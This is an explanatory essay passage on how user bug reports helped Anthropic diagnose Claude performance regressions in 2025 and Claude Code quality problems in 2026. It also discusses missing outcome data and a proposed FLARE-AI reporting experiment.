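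Anthropic said that three infrastructure bugs in 2025 produced "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause" (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). The company's tests missed the decline in Claude's performance, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, points out that the company's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore couldn't examine some of the failures they needed to reproduce.

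The chance of reproducing the routing fault depended heavily on when and where somebody tried. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If each request had been routed independently, 20 attempts would have had a 15% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. During the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests, which would have raised that chance to 97%. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's service and was below 0.0004% on Google's, where a developer testing the right model would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

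Once a message had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so one user could get a run of poor answers while another, sending the same messages, got none. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted, so the share of users affected was much higher than the share of requests.

Reports that gave the model, the access route, the date and the symptom would probably have helped engineers tell the three faults apart. The date mattered because complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. The company had no clear way to connect reports with recent changes, so nobody immediately linked the complaints to that change.

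Anthropic didn't always wait to reproduce a fault before fixing it. It never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change on that model as a precaution. It also switched from an approximate to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, accepting a small loss of efficiency. A triager following Mozilla's definitions could have closed the Sonnet 4 complaints as WORKSFORME.

In its incident log *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports that helped us identify and isolate these bugs", but didn't specify which details had helped.

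### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode in spring 2026 involved changes to the software around the model. Anthropic explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it began investigating complaints in early March, but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code initially reproduced the problems, but the company eventually found three causes.

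The first was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium had given slightly worse results and much shorter delays on most tasks. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the decision. Claude Code had been working as intended, so these reports succeeded by changing Anthropic's mind about what the default should be.

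The second cause was an ordinary software bug. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept losing the record of why it had chosen an approach. The missing reproduction step was leaving the session idle for more than an hour, which users would have had little reason to mention.

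An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested the public version. Finding the cause took over a week, and Anthropic released a fix on 10 April. The company later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Reading code can therefore sometimes replace reproducing the bug, provided the fault is in ordinary code and not in a model's weights.

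The third cause was an instruction Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more and to write even less between actions. Weeks of testing had found no harm. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

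No single user could have measured such a small drop. Detecting a fall in a model's success rate from 70% to 67% would take about 3,800 tasks per version, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two versions. Many users might still have noticed that some answers were too short, and engineers could have used those examples to decide where to look.

Anthropic says that people who used its feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples" online allowed it to find and fix the problems. This is the most direct statement from a developer that reproducible reports led to fixes. But Anthropic made it in a thank-you at the end of an apology, didn't link any example to a particular fix, and gave equal credit to feedback that may have contained no reproduction steps.

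The most detailed outside report came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing code straight away. InfoQ says these symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later identified, though the company's account doesn't confirm every claim.

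A member of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed part of the diagnosis. bcherny said one setting that appeared to reduce the model's reasoning only hid it from the screen. A reporter can therefore notice a real change but misidentify its cause.

Outsiders also struggled to tell whether the fixes had worked. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user found the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counteract them and thought the results improved. This is weak evidence that the instructions had done harm, because it is one person's impression without a measured comparison, though InfoQ treats it as confirmation. Other users complained that Claude Code passed some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and showed this only in detailed logs. Someone who reported a failure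 in one of those tasks could easily have named the wrong model.

### The missing outcome data

These cases are a biased sample. Companies publish accounts of major problems they have solved, but they write much less often about reports they rejected, misunderstood or never read. The accounts also leave out how many reports arrived, what share contained reproduction steps, and whether engineers acted sooner on the reports that had them.

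AI models seem to have no public equivalent of Bugzilla's archives. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive. The panel's decisions on the DEF CON reports were mainly about payment rather than fixes.

FLARE-AI could help fill the gap, because it collects the same information about many developers' models. Longpre and colleagues list its effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination as future research. In testing so far, they have found confusing parts of the form, such as unclear terms and missing "unknown" options. Since FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports centrally, researchers would also need the organisations that receive them to share what happened next.

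A useful dataset would record what each report contained when it arrived, how the developer classified it, what the developer changed, and the failure rate on new prompts before and after the change. Without those failure rates, "fixed" could mean anything from a retrained model to a blocked phrase.

Even with such data, skilled reporters might do better for reasons unrelated to their steps, as in the bug-tracker studies. FLARE-AI could avoid this problem with an experiment that shows a random half of reporters a field for the number of runs and failures. Researchers could then compare the share of reports from each half that led to a fix. If the field raised that share from 20% to 25%, they would need about 1,100 reports in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
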